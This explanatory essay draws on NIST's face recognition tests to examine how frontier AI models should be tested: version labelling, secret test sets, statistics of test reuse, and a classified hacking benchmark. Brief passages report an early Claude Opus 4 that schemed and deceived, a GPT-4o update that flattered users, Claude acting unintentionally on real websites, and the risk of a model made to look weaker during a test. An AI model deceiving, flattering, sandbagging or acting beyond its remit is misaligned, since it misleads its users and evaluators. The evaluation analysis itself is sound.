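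An open test also accumulates old software. Under NIST's 2019 rule, a developer's two newest algorithms counted as "new", and NIST ran them on all current tests. When the developer submitted a third, the oldest became "old", and NIST would not normally run it on photographs acquired later. NIST archives the results for old algorithms but ordinarily keeps them off the main page. Grother and colleagues admit that a retired algorithm may be better than the ones that replaced it.

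This rule is a mild inconvenience for developers but can be a problem for their customers. If a company submits every four months, its first algorithm is no longer among its two most recent after eight months, but a police force or passport office may keep the same software for years. When NIST acquires a new collection of photographs, say of older people or from worse cameras, such a customer will probably find no result for the version it uses. The rule is still reasonable, because NIST would otherwise have to run every algorithm it has ever received on every new collection.

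NIST has also changed the test material. In early 2019 it replaced the police mugshots it had used since February 2017 with a set in which fewer photographs carried the wrong person's name. Measured false non-match rates (FNMR) fell substantially as a result, and a reader comparing old and new editions of the report could have mistaken the drop for progress by the developers. The new set also spanned 17 years, which let NIST measure how well the algorithms recognize people as they age. In the same year NIST dropped algorithms that needed graphics processors (GPUs) and removed some that no longer worked.

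This upkeep needs machines, staff and money, and the program stopped twice in 2025. The first stop was a planned closure of NIST's face recognition, face analysis and iris tests until September 8 to renew its computers and add datasets, Biometric Update reported. Federal funding then lapsed on October 1, and NIST suspended the same three programs, processing no submissions and answering no questions until funding returned. Companies time product launches and sales campaigns to new results, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*.

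The delay usually did little harm to established face recognition companies, because they could keep selling software that NIST had already tested. Newcomers had more to lose, at least in Virginia, where the state may not approve face recognition for police use until NIST has evaluated it. A pause in testing frontier models before release would do more harm. Developers don't delay a launch while a laboratory moves to new servers, so any model launched during the pause would reach the public untested by the government.

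### The version tested and the version sold

NIST doesn't require submissions to be on sale. Its agreement requires only stable software that fits the interface, and NIST (2020) describes the algorithms in its identification report as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. Commercial products contain much more than an algorithm. NIST's *FRIF TE Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N)* (2024), which covers a related fingerprint test, explains that the test is of the matching algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself".

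NIST found that versions of one company's software usually differ less than the software of different companies, but that one version may still miss ten times as many people as another. A buyer therefore needs the version number as well as the company's name. NIST used to publish a hash of each main library, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if even one character does. The 2018 plan replaced the hash with a small text file in which the developer identifies the version. NIST publishes its contents so that customers can ask for the product built from what NIST tested. Both methods depend on the customer asking and the vendor answering truthfully, though a customer could in principle check the file against a hash.

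Virginia's police did keep track of the algorithms they used, under a 2022 state law that required them to report the algorithms publicly every year until the requirement expired in July 2026. In their report for 2022, the Virginia State Police named RankOne-014, made by Rank One Computing and supplied inside DataWorks Plus's case management product. They wrote that the algorithms "are automatically updated during routine system maintenance" and described NIST's tests as quality assurance. By March 2024, when the police stopped using the system, it ran RankOne-015, according to Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2024*. For 2023, the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) lists "RankOne-01", which is one digit short of a NIST label.

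Nobody was harmed, because the police reported no searches in those years. Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) records no replacement product. NIST had tested RankOne-014's successor and its maker's earlier work, and the update may well have improved the system. But the police received it through maintenance, without anyone deciding that the new version was acceptable, and a version NIST had never seen could have arrived the same way. "Quality assurance" was the wrong term for the test, because NIST ran Rank One's library on its own computers and never examined the system the police had installed.

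Virginia's purchasing office now approves algorithms by number, for example clearviewai-001 and idemia-011. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) also tells police forces to confirm with the vendor that the algorithm they use is the one that met the state's accuracy thresholds. This is sensible, but it relies on the vendor's word, and the answer holds only until the next update.

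When NIST's validation program certifies a cryptographic module, such as encryption software, the certificate lists the vendor, the version tested, and the environment in which the laboratory tested it. If the vendor then fixes a security hole, the repaired version is not validated, but the original, with the hole, keeps its validation. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated December 2026) strongly recommends installing the fix anyway and having an accredited laboratory test the new version quickly. NIST offers a faster route for repairs to publicly known flaws. Each agency decides whether to run the unvalidated version in the meantime.

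Federal rules tell agencies to use validated modules and also to patch their software. When the two conflict for cloud services, FedRAMP (2025) generally prefers the patch. It lets cloud companies follow an "update stream", the latest version of a module whether or not anyone has validated the changes, if they can show that they submit major new versions for validation within six months of release. FedRAMP's current rules, *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), also accept updates to a validated module. In October 2026 FedRAMP added the limit that a new encryption algorithm introduced by an update doesn't inherit the module's status.

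This compromise works because a security patch typically changes only a few lines of code, so most of the old test result still applies. Retraining a neural network can change every parameter at once, so engineers can't isolate what changed and vouch for the rest. An old result is therefore weaker evidence about the next version of face recognition software or an AI model than about the next version of an encryption module. An institute that copied FedRAMP's approach would have to retest a sample of behavior after each update, because it couldn't work out from the update itself what to retest.

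### When the questions go to the developer

For NIST's tests, vendors submit their software and NIST runs it on data it holds. A government that tests a closed frontier model usually sends its questions over a network to the developer's servers instead, so it ends up with a record of the answers but no copy of the model.

NIST's validation step has no equivalent in such a test. The institute can't show that the model on the server matches the one the developer ran, because it has no second copy to compare. It also may not be able to repeat the test or run a better one later, because the developer may have retired the model. When the pandemic came, NIST could run algorithms it already held on photographs with masks drawn on. Some developers sell access to dated snapshots that they promise not to change, which helps while they remain available.

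A product's name does not reliably identify the model in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering its users. The name stayed the same throughout. A test in early April could not have detected the flattery, which came with the update, and results from the last week of April would have been out of date by May.

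The obvious remedy is to bring the model to the tester, as NIST does. This is easy in principle with open-weight models, and CAISI has run DeepSeek's models on its own servers. The downloaded file doesn't change, and anyone can compute its hash. Developers of closed models are far more reluctant, because the weights are the most valuable thing they own and a thief could use them at once. Hardware is also a problem, since NIST designed its 2018 face test for ordinary processors with 192 gigabytes of memory, while the largest AI models need racks of expensive GPUs. In the new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, NIST still runs models itself where developers will accept this. It also invites owners of unpublished datasets to contribute tasks and see how leading models perform on them.

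When a model is tested before release, the final version may not exist yet, so testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. In 2025 Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic kept training, and wrote in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release, that it had largely fixed the problem. That may be right, but Apollo's findings were about the early version, and readers had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own findings about the released one. NIST treats a repaired algorithm as a new submission with a new number and tests it again.

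Institutes also ask for a version that is never released to the public. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), Anthropic described giving the two governments' testers several configurations of its system, from models with no safeguards to models with all of them. Testing the protected versions shows how hard it is to get past the refusals. A report that gives a single score for "the model" without naming the configuration tested is close to useless. Each configuration should have its own label, just as NIST labels two libraries from the same developer separately.

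Frontier AI testers also have little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when they had previously had months, and that testers often worked on checkpoints. OpenAI said the checkpoints were essentially the same as the models it released. NIST asks for a stable library and takes about as long as the test needs, since a score is still useful if it comes a month late. A tester with a week to assess a model about to reach hundreds of millions of people has to leave some questions out. In September 2026 American developers held models back from the British institute for 17 days, which could have used up all the time available for such a test.

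### The setup is part of what is tested

NIST avoids arguments about settings by making each developer pack everything into the library. But an AI model can't do much without instructions, tools, a way to keep notes, and software that passes its actions on to the task. Someone has to build this setup, and the score depends on how well they do it.

On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the nonprofit ARC Prize in which a model has to work out unfamiliar environments, the same model got very different scores under two test setups. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but it scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to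 Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), so it ranks ahead of OpenAI's model on that setup but behind it if the 100% score is used instead.

Both of Astra's numbers are useful. The standard setup treats every model alike, which a comparison needs, although it may suit one company's model and hamper another's. The adapted setup comes closer to showing how much a model can do when someone puts effort into the setup. For a test of dangerous abilities the second number matters more, because a criminal group has no reason to keep to the standard setup. An institute that ran only a standard setup could report a reassuring 70% for a model capable of 100%. The dispute over Amazon's Rekognition was a smaller version of this problem, with thresholds of 80% and 99% giving opposite impressions of the same service.

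Testers also have to decide whether to give an AI agent internet access, which can let it do damage outside the laboratory. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. NIST's face libraries never had internet access, and a face matcher doesn't need it, but many customers use AI agents specifically to act on the web. Testing an agent without web access is therefore safer but less faithful to the product. Testers should publish next to the score whether they used live sites, imitation sites or no web access.

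## Keeping test material secret when the test is repeated

NIST's test photographs never leave its computers, and the software that reads them has no way to send anything out. But NIST publishes the scores, and a developer can learn about the hidden photographs from scores alone. Suppose a company submits two versions of its software that differ in one setting, and keeps the new setting if the second version misses fewer people. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may come from quirks of NIST's photographs, such as a batch of badly lit pictures from one police station. The company can't tell which is which. If it does this for years, its software will suit NIST's photographs better than anyone else's, which statisticians call overfitting to the test set.

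NIST's reports break error rates down by population group and type of image, so a company whose software fails on one type can collect more photographs of that type. This is a good use of a public test, because customers get software that works better on difficult pictures. Any part of the gain on NIST's photographs that disappears on a customer's photographs of the same type is overfitting.

### NIST's defenses

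NIST gets its photographs from government operations. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, describe six collections: frontal mugshots, profile mugshots, webcam pictures, photographs from immigration applications, pictures taken in immigration lanes, and pictures taken at kiosks for registered travelers. NIST keeps all six from developers. The secrecy also makes the test more realistic, because developers seldom see their customers' photographs either. Cloud services may be an exception, because their customers upload pictures to the developer.

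Sequestration probably leaves a small part of the test material exposed. Arrest photographs are public records in much of the United States, so a company that copies pictures from the web may unknowingly have pictures of some of the people in NIST's mugshot collection, or even the same pictures.

NIST supplies no training data and few samples. When developers asked for examples of the image types, Grother and colleagues replied that people already know what visa photographs look like, because the photographs roughly follow an international standard. They pointed developers to public collections for mugshots and press photographs.

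Developers may also submit only once every four calendar months. Besides saving computing, the rule's stated purpose is to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data." It slows tuning but doesn't stop it. Statisticians have worked out how its benefit depends on the size of the test and the number of entries.

### How much reuse can inflate a score

Every score contains some luck. A system that would answer 90% of all possible questions correctly will get about 900 right out of 1,000, but rarely exactly 900. The standard error, the typical deviation, is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good systems and advertises only the best result. If the luck of each entry were independent, the best score would be about 1.9 points too high on average, and the company would advertise about 91.9% for a system whose true score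 is 90%. With three entries, the best score would be about 0.8 points too high.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) gives the general rates for a test with $n$ items and $k$ entries. If the developer chose all the entries before seeing any score, luck can inflate the best score by about $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. The chance that a single entry's score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, and the chance that at least one of $k$ entries is off by that much is at most $k$ times that bound. To keep the combined bound constant as $k$ grows, $\varepsilon$ has to grow only as fast as $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises the possible inflation by a factor of about 1.4.

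The inflation is much worse when the developer uses each score to design the next entry. It can then reach about $\sqrt{k/n}$, so going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that achieves this rate on a test of yes-or-no questions without any knowledge of the subject. The attacker fills in $k$ answer sheets at random, submits them all, and keeps those that got at least half the questions right. For the final entry, the attacker gives each question the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

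This works because each kept sheet did slightly better than chance. Each of its answers is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the vote adds up those small advantages. On a test of 1,000 questions, the vote of 100 random sheets scores about 57%, while the luckiest single sheet scores about 54%. With 1,000 sheets, the vote scores about 71% and the luckiest sheet about 55%. All of these would score about 50% on fresh questions.

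Rounding published scores is a weak defense. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works unless the tester rounds to steps larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a test of $n$ questions, or more than three percentage points for 1,000 questions.

A face recognition company could in principle mount the same attack without seeing any of the test photographs. It would build small pseudo-random changes into each library and combine the changes that happened to score well. But at one submission every four months, the company would need 33 years to submit 100 libraries.

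NIST's tests are also much bigger than 1,000 items. The identification test that Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka describe included 331,201 searches for people who weren't in the database. At a threshold where one search in 400 raises a false alarm, that makes about 828 false alarms, and chance typically moves the count by about 29 either way, or 3.5%. Differences between developers are often far larger. The size of its tests probably protects NIST's results at least as well as the submission limit does.

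The inflation of 1.9 points in the example holds only if the 27 entries make unrelated mistakes. Real entries tend to fail on the same items. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Shared mistakes make the chance differences between scores smaller, so the best entry gains less from luck. Overlap that large would cut the inflation by somewhat more than a third.

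| Equally good entries | Time to submit them at NIST's pace | Best score too high by, if entries are independent | Best score too high by, if entries overlap like the ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 3 years | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 27 | Almost 9 years | 1.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 33 years | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |

The shared part of the luck remains. It moves all scores up or down together, so it hardly affects a ranking, but it matters a great deal when somebody compares a score with a fixed pass mark.

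### Answering less

Instead of limiting entries, a tester can give away less with each reply. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning contests, in which teams submit repeatedly and watch their places on a public leaderboard. It works like this:

1. The host chooses a step, say one percentage point, and starts with no score on the board.
2. A team submits an entry, and the host computes its error rate on the hidden data.
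3. If the error rate beats the team's previous best by more than the step, the host publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step, and records it as the team's best.
4. If not, the host publishes the old best again. The team learns only that the entry wasn't a clear improvement.

The random-answer attack fails against this because nearly all the random sheets get the same reply, so the attacker can't tell which ones were lucky. The proof uses the fact that an error rate starting at 100% or less can fall by a whole step only a limited number of times. The host can therefore give only a limited number of different sequences of replies, and there are only a limited number of entries that an attacker reacting to those replies could submit. The simple calculation for entries fixed in advance then covers all of them at once.

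Blum and Hardt prove that, with $k$ entries and $n$ test items, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and that no method can do better than about $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. The upper bound is too loose to use as a numerical estimate, since the expression comes to more than 20 percentage points with 1,000 items and 100 entries. It matters because the number of entries appears only inside a logarithm, so the bound grows slowly as entries are added.

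Their experiments are more encouraging. A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, based on how much the new entry's mistakes differ from the old one's. Blum and Hardt ran the attack against this version and against an ordinary leaderboard, using 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard's scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the error that luck alone would produce. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's own, so honest contestants would have lost very little.

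The Ladder is vulnerable to participants who use multiple accounts, a problem also familiar from vendor tests. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the amount of hidden data the host needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so if a team has ten accounts, the host needs ten times as much data. NIST's rules about email domains and company names guard against the same trick.

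However, a government tester couldn't use the Ladder for its public reports, because the host never reveals that a new version is worse than the old one. Buyers need to know that, since the vendor may be selling the new version. The Ladder would better suit a private first round, such as the one in NIST's 2024 video test, where the scores serve only to help developers improve.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different scheme, the reusable holdout. The developer has a practice set that it can study freely, and the tester has a hidden set of the same kind. The developer asks for a measurement, such as the accuracy of a new version, and the tester computes it on both sets. If the two results differ by less than a small threshold, to which the tester adds a little random noise, the tester replies with the practice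 result, which the developer could have worked out alone. If they differ by more, the developer has overfitted to the practice set, and the tester replies with the hidden result plus some noise. After a fixed number of these noisy replies, the tester stops answering any questions.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for answering questions about a dataset so that the answers would barely change if any one record were different. This prevents developers from detecting single records and tuning to them. The number of questions the tester can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as only a limited number reveal overfitting.

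Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with data in which the attributes had no relation to the labels. They created 10,000 practice records and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes most strongly associated with the label in the practice set, kept those that showed the same association in the hidden set, and built a classifier from them. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the hidden set, but its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable holdout in place, the analyst got an accurate estimate.

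NIST couldn't adopt this for its face recognition tests without publishing a practice set, which would mean publishing people's arrest and visa photographs. An institute that tests AI models on questions its own staff write could adopt it much more easily.

### Overfitting in practice

Reusing test data has distorted the results of contests and benchmarks less than these worst cases suggest. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle as clear evidence of the problem, because scores on its reused test data were frequently inflated compared with the same entries' scores on unused data. But a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes similar results for ImageNet, where models ranked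 in nearly the same order on new images, even after thousands of papers had reused the old ones for years.

In the most direct experiment, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each type of model they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then chose the best combination once by its score on separate validation data, as textbooks require, and once by its score on the test. They repeated this 30 times per type. Choosing on the test inflated the scores on every task, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how the data was divided. The ranking of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test in the same way.

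Thirty blind tries are a mild form of tuning, and no large contract depended on the results of these studies. Fregonara and colleagues also stress that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test with one tuned honestly. They cite a 2026 study in which a single deliberately tuned model reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. So a submission limit matters partly because it is the same for every company.

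ImageNet models kept their ranking on the new images, but their accuracy dropped by 11 to 14%, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. A buyer choosing between two products can accept that drop because the ranking is enough, but an official deciding whether a model has crossed a danger line needs a reliable score.

### Progress sets and yearly renewal

In its translation evaluations, NIST could never withhold the questions from participants, because they ran their systems on their own computers. NIST sent them foreign-language texts, and they sent back translations. With new texts each time, participants were not tested on material they had already received, but nobody could tell whether the translations had improved or the texts had become easier.

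In 2008 NIST therefore added a progress set of Arabic and Chinese texts, which it reused unchanged in 2009 and 2012. It relied on participants not to study the texts between rounds. After the last round, the texts and their reference translations became available to researchers, who could then check them. NIST's speech recognition evaluations of the early 2000s also used a fixed progress set alongside new recordings.

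A progress set loses its value slowly because the tester rarely uses it. Three uses in four years give a participant little to tune to, even if it cheats a bit. In a 2019 challenge for software that recognizes speakers by voice, NIST let teams submit many times but scored the running leaderboard on about 30% of the trials and kept the other 70% for the final result. Kaggle split its data the same way for the photo-quality contest.

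The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) renews its test material the most. Each year participants receive a large collection of documents and a set of new search topics, often 50, and return a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST's assessors then read the highest-ranked documents from all the entries and decide which are relevant. The answer key therefore doesn't exist while the systems are running, so nobody can steal it. NIST then releases the topics and judgments, which researchers use as practice material.

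When the test material changes every year, scores from different years aren't comparable. A group at Cornell University got around this by keeping the old versions of its search system and running all of them on every year's topics, and found that effectiveness had roughly doubled in TREC's first six years or so. This method needs working copies of old systems. NIST has them for face recognition, but testers of closed AI models mostly don't. Some test material is also impractical to replace every year. Assessors can write 50 search topics in a few weeks, but no one can produce 12 million new mugshots every year.

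### Errors that outsiders can't find

When test data are public, outsiders find mistakes in them. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, call NIST's team reputable and its test sets first-rate, but point out that independent experts can't check the photographs for flaws. People accept the figures because NIST published them, without peer review of the data.

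NIST has found errors itself. Besides the wrongly named mugshots that it replaced in the verification test in 2019, it removed a group of unsuitable images from the identification test in March 2020. Most were side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Measured miss rates fell for every algorithm, although the developers had not changed them, because the earlier rates had counted failures to match these images as algorithm errors.

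The correction also changed a conclusion. NIST had compared databases holding only a recent photograph of each person with databases holding all of a person's photographs over the years. Miss rates fell further for the recent photographs, and according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, searches of these were now more accurate. A police force that had read the earlier edition might have chosen to keep all the photographs in its database.

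Hidden errors in the answer key matter more as the software improves. By early 2021 the best algorithms were failing to put the right person first in about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. If one search in a thousand had the wrong name attached, the key would have about as many errors as the software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka say that some of the highest-scoring false matches come from people listed in the database under two identities, so the error is in the key.

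Knott and colleagues suggest testing with fresh material instead of secret material. They gathered photographs of celebrities and Olympic athletes that websites had published only shortly before, so developers were unlikely to have trained on them. They then compared five commercial cloud services for face recognition, including Amazon's Rekognition, using the services' own match scores to work out which pictures under a name were of the same person. They also labeled the pictures by hand, which took 200 hours, and the results agreed closely. The services were less accurate on Asian women.

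That is a useful check on products NIST doesn't test, and anyone can repeat it. But the larger collection held 58,600 usable faces, compared with NIST's millions, and press photographs of athletes aren't much like pictures from a border kiosk. The photographs also work as fresh test material only once, because after a year on the web they may be in somebody's training data.

### Public benchmarks and questions sent over a network

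AI developers train their models on much of the public web, so test questions and answers posted online can end up in the training data without anyone intending to cheat, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may then repeat an answer it remembers, and the tester can't easily tell this from reasoning. One way to measure contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several models scored markedly lower on the new problems, though the strongest showed little difference.

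A submission limit can't protect a public benchmark, because the developer can run the benchmark thousands of times in private before announcing a score. Reporting those runs selectively is gaming, but the arithmetic is the same as for the 27 entries above.

Secrecy protects a test of a closed AI model less than it protects NIST's face test, which runs on a machine with no connection to the vendor. When a government tests a closed model on the developer's servers, it has to send the developer the questions. A contract can forbid the company to store or read them, and a company that breaks it takes a serious risk, but the government still has to rely on the company's promise. ARC Prize deals with this by keeping two hidden sets for its ARC-AGI-2 test. It uses one, called semi-private, for commercial models that it can reach only over a network, and saves the other for contestants whose software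 runs offline.

An institute can check whether questions have leaked by mixing last year's questions with new ones of equal difficulty. If a model does much better on the old ones, the institute should retire them. This method uses a progress set to measure leakage instead of progress.

Unlike NIST, institutes also have a reason to give away information, because they want the developer to fix whatever the test uncovers. If an institute reports that a model helped with 12 of 40 requests about a dangerous pathogen, the developer will want to see the 12, and may then train the model to refuse exactly those. That would raise the next score whether or not the model had become safer. An institute could give the developer one set of questions to use for fixes and score the revised model on another set that the developer has never seen. This would require far more questions, and experts who can write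 them are scarce and expensive.

In tests of dangerous abilities, the developer may prefer a low score. The same statistics then apply in reverse, and the lowest score among 27 equally capable versions will be about 1.9 points too low.

### The classified hacking benchmark

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order (No. 14409) that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, tells several departments to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends military networks, decides which models qualify. NIST's director has only a consulting role.

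The order also calls for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organizations that get early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The government and the developer choose the partners together. The order says that this section doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. It still hadn't published the framework in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

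The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. A realistic hacking test may contain software flaws that nobody has repaired yet and working methods for exploiting them, and publishing those would help the attackers whom the order is meant to stop. Classification lets the NSA include techniques that it would never show to a civilian laboratory. It also keeps the test out of training data, whereas an unclassified hacking benchmark starts to lose its value as soon as people discuss the solutions online.

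However, the government can't send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server. Either the model has to run on a classified system, which some cloud companies operate, or the testers have to leave out the most sensitive questions. The order promises to protect developers' confidentiality and intellectual property during access, but it doesn't specify where the model will run.

The critics mostly accept secret questions but object to how much else is secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) says few people would object to evaluating hacking abilities on its own. The think tank IAPS noted in June that the order did not specify how the government would decide which systems are covered. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can find out whether its system is covered only by approaching the government, according to *A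 Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* in the newsletter hightechir. The newsletter argues that this and the commercial value of helping to choose the trusted partners will push companies into a scheme that is voluntary on paper. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, also calls the scheme voluntary in name only.

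In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu also objects that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, so a company can't judge whether it is eligible.

NIST's record supports Liu's worry about mistakes. Tattoos and T-shirts stayed in the test set until 2020, even though NIST's staff had years of experience and dozens of companies were studying every edition of the results. A classified benchmark will have far fewer readers. The number of tasks also matters, and the government hasn't published it. On a test of 50 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so roughly one time in six it will score 57% or more by luck. If the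 threshold were 55%, the same model could be covered after one run of the test and not after the next.

An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of tasks, the scoring method or the margin of error, so the government could publish all of them. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because it might reveal what the NSA thinks a dangerous hacker can do. The usual argument for hiding it is that developers would otherwise aim to score just below it, but the public would be safer if a developer did so by actually making its model a worse hacker. The risk is that a developer would make the model only look worse during the test, and keeping the threshold secret doesn't prevent that.

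Outside experts can review test material that is kept secret from the public. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors of the government's evaluation standards. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Liu concedes that another layer of review takes time. But the centers could examine the tasks and the answer key before any model arrives, so the review would not have to use any of a developer's 30 days.

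## What the scores measure

A face recognition algorithm's similarity score for two photographs has meaning only within that algorithm. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives four algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. IDEMIA's 2024 algorithm scored the pair 6803.72 and Paravision's 2025 algorithm scored it 0.4118, both strong matches. Cogent's 2014 algorithm scored it 2521, a failed match.

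To interpret such numbers, NIST measures how often each algorithm scores a pair of strangers that high. The IDEMIA and Paravision algorithms would each score fewer than one pair of strangers in two million as high as the two Lennons, while Cogent's would score 48% of pairs that high. NIST therefore compares algorithms by their error rates.

### Two error rates and one threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons of different people that a system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly declares no match. Raising the threshold for declaring a match lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so a vendor can set the threshold to reach any FMR it wants. For example, a system that rejects every comparison has an FMR of zero and an FNMR of 100%.

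A claim of "99% accuracy" means little if it covers only one kind of error. A legal minimum, such as the 98% that Virginia requires of police systems, also needs a stated false match rate (FMR). NIST therefore reports one error rate at a fixed value of the other. Its border results are false non-match rates at an FMR of one in a million. At an FMR of one in 10,000, every algorithm would miss fewer people, and the ranking might change, because some algorithms lose more matches than others as the threshold goes up.

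Choosing which FMR to fix is a policy decision. Apple states a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, and warns that it is higher for twins, siblings and children under 13. In slides on its search tests, NIST says a threshold suits automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in. A detective investigating a crime may prefer to use no threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of candidates, such as eight, however weak their scores. Every search in that mode produces false candidates, so the useful measure is how often the right person is among them. An algorithm that is excellent at this task can be mediocre at screening passengers.

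### From one comparison to a search

An FMR that is harmless at a gate can be useless in a search. A search of 1.6 million people involves 1.6 million comparisons, each with its own chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns at least one false match, called the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

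where $N$ is the number of people in the database. When the result is small, it is close to $N \times \text{FMR}$.

| FMR | Average false matches per search of 1.6 million people | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0016 | 0.16% |

Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against a list of 500 known cheats, with the false match rate set at one in a million. Each honest visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match, so the casino would make about five false accusations on a day with 10,000 visitors. If its list grew to 5,000 people, it would make about 50 a day unless it raised the threshold.

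The formula doesn't fit every product. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, most search algorithms make $N$ separate comparisons, but a significant minority don't. Some adjust their scores so that the FPIR stays about the same as the database grows. The only way to find out how such an algorithm behaves is to run searches with it, which is a good reason for NIST to test 1:1 and 1:N separately.

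### How many trials a rate needs

Biometrics testers use a rule of thumb called the rule of 30: they need to see at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Chance typically moves a count of 30 by about its square root, 5.5, which is 18% of the count. The 90% range is about 1.6 times as wide, or about 30%. Measuring a false match rate of one in a million this precisely therefore takes about 30 million comparisons of different people.

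That is fairly easy to do for faces. Pairing photographs of 7,750 different people in every possible way gives 30 million comparisons, which take about 50 minutes on one processor core at NIST's speed limit. But each person appears in 7,749 of those comparisons, so one man with a very common kind of face may cause several of the 30 errors, and the true uncertainty is larger than the rule implies. A test in which each person appeared only once would need 60 million people.

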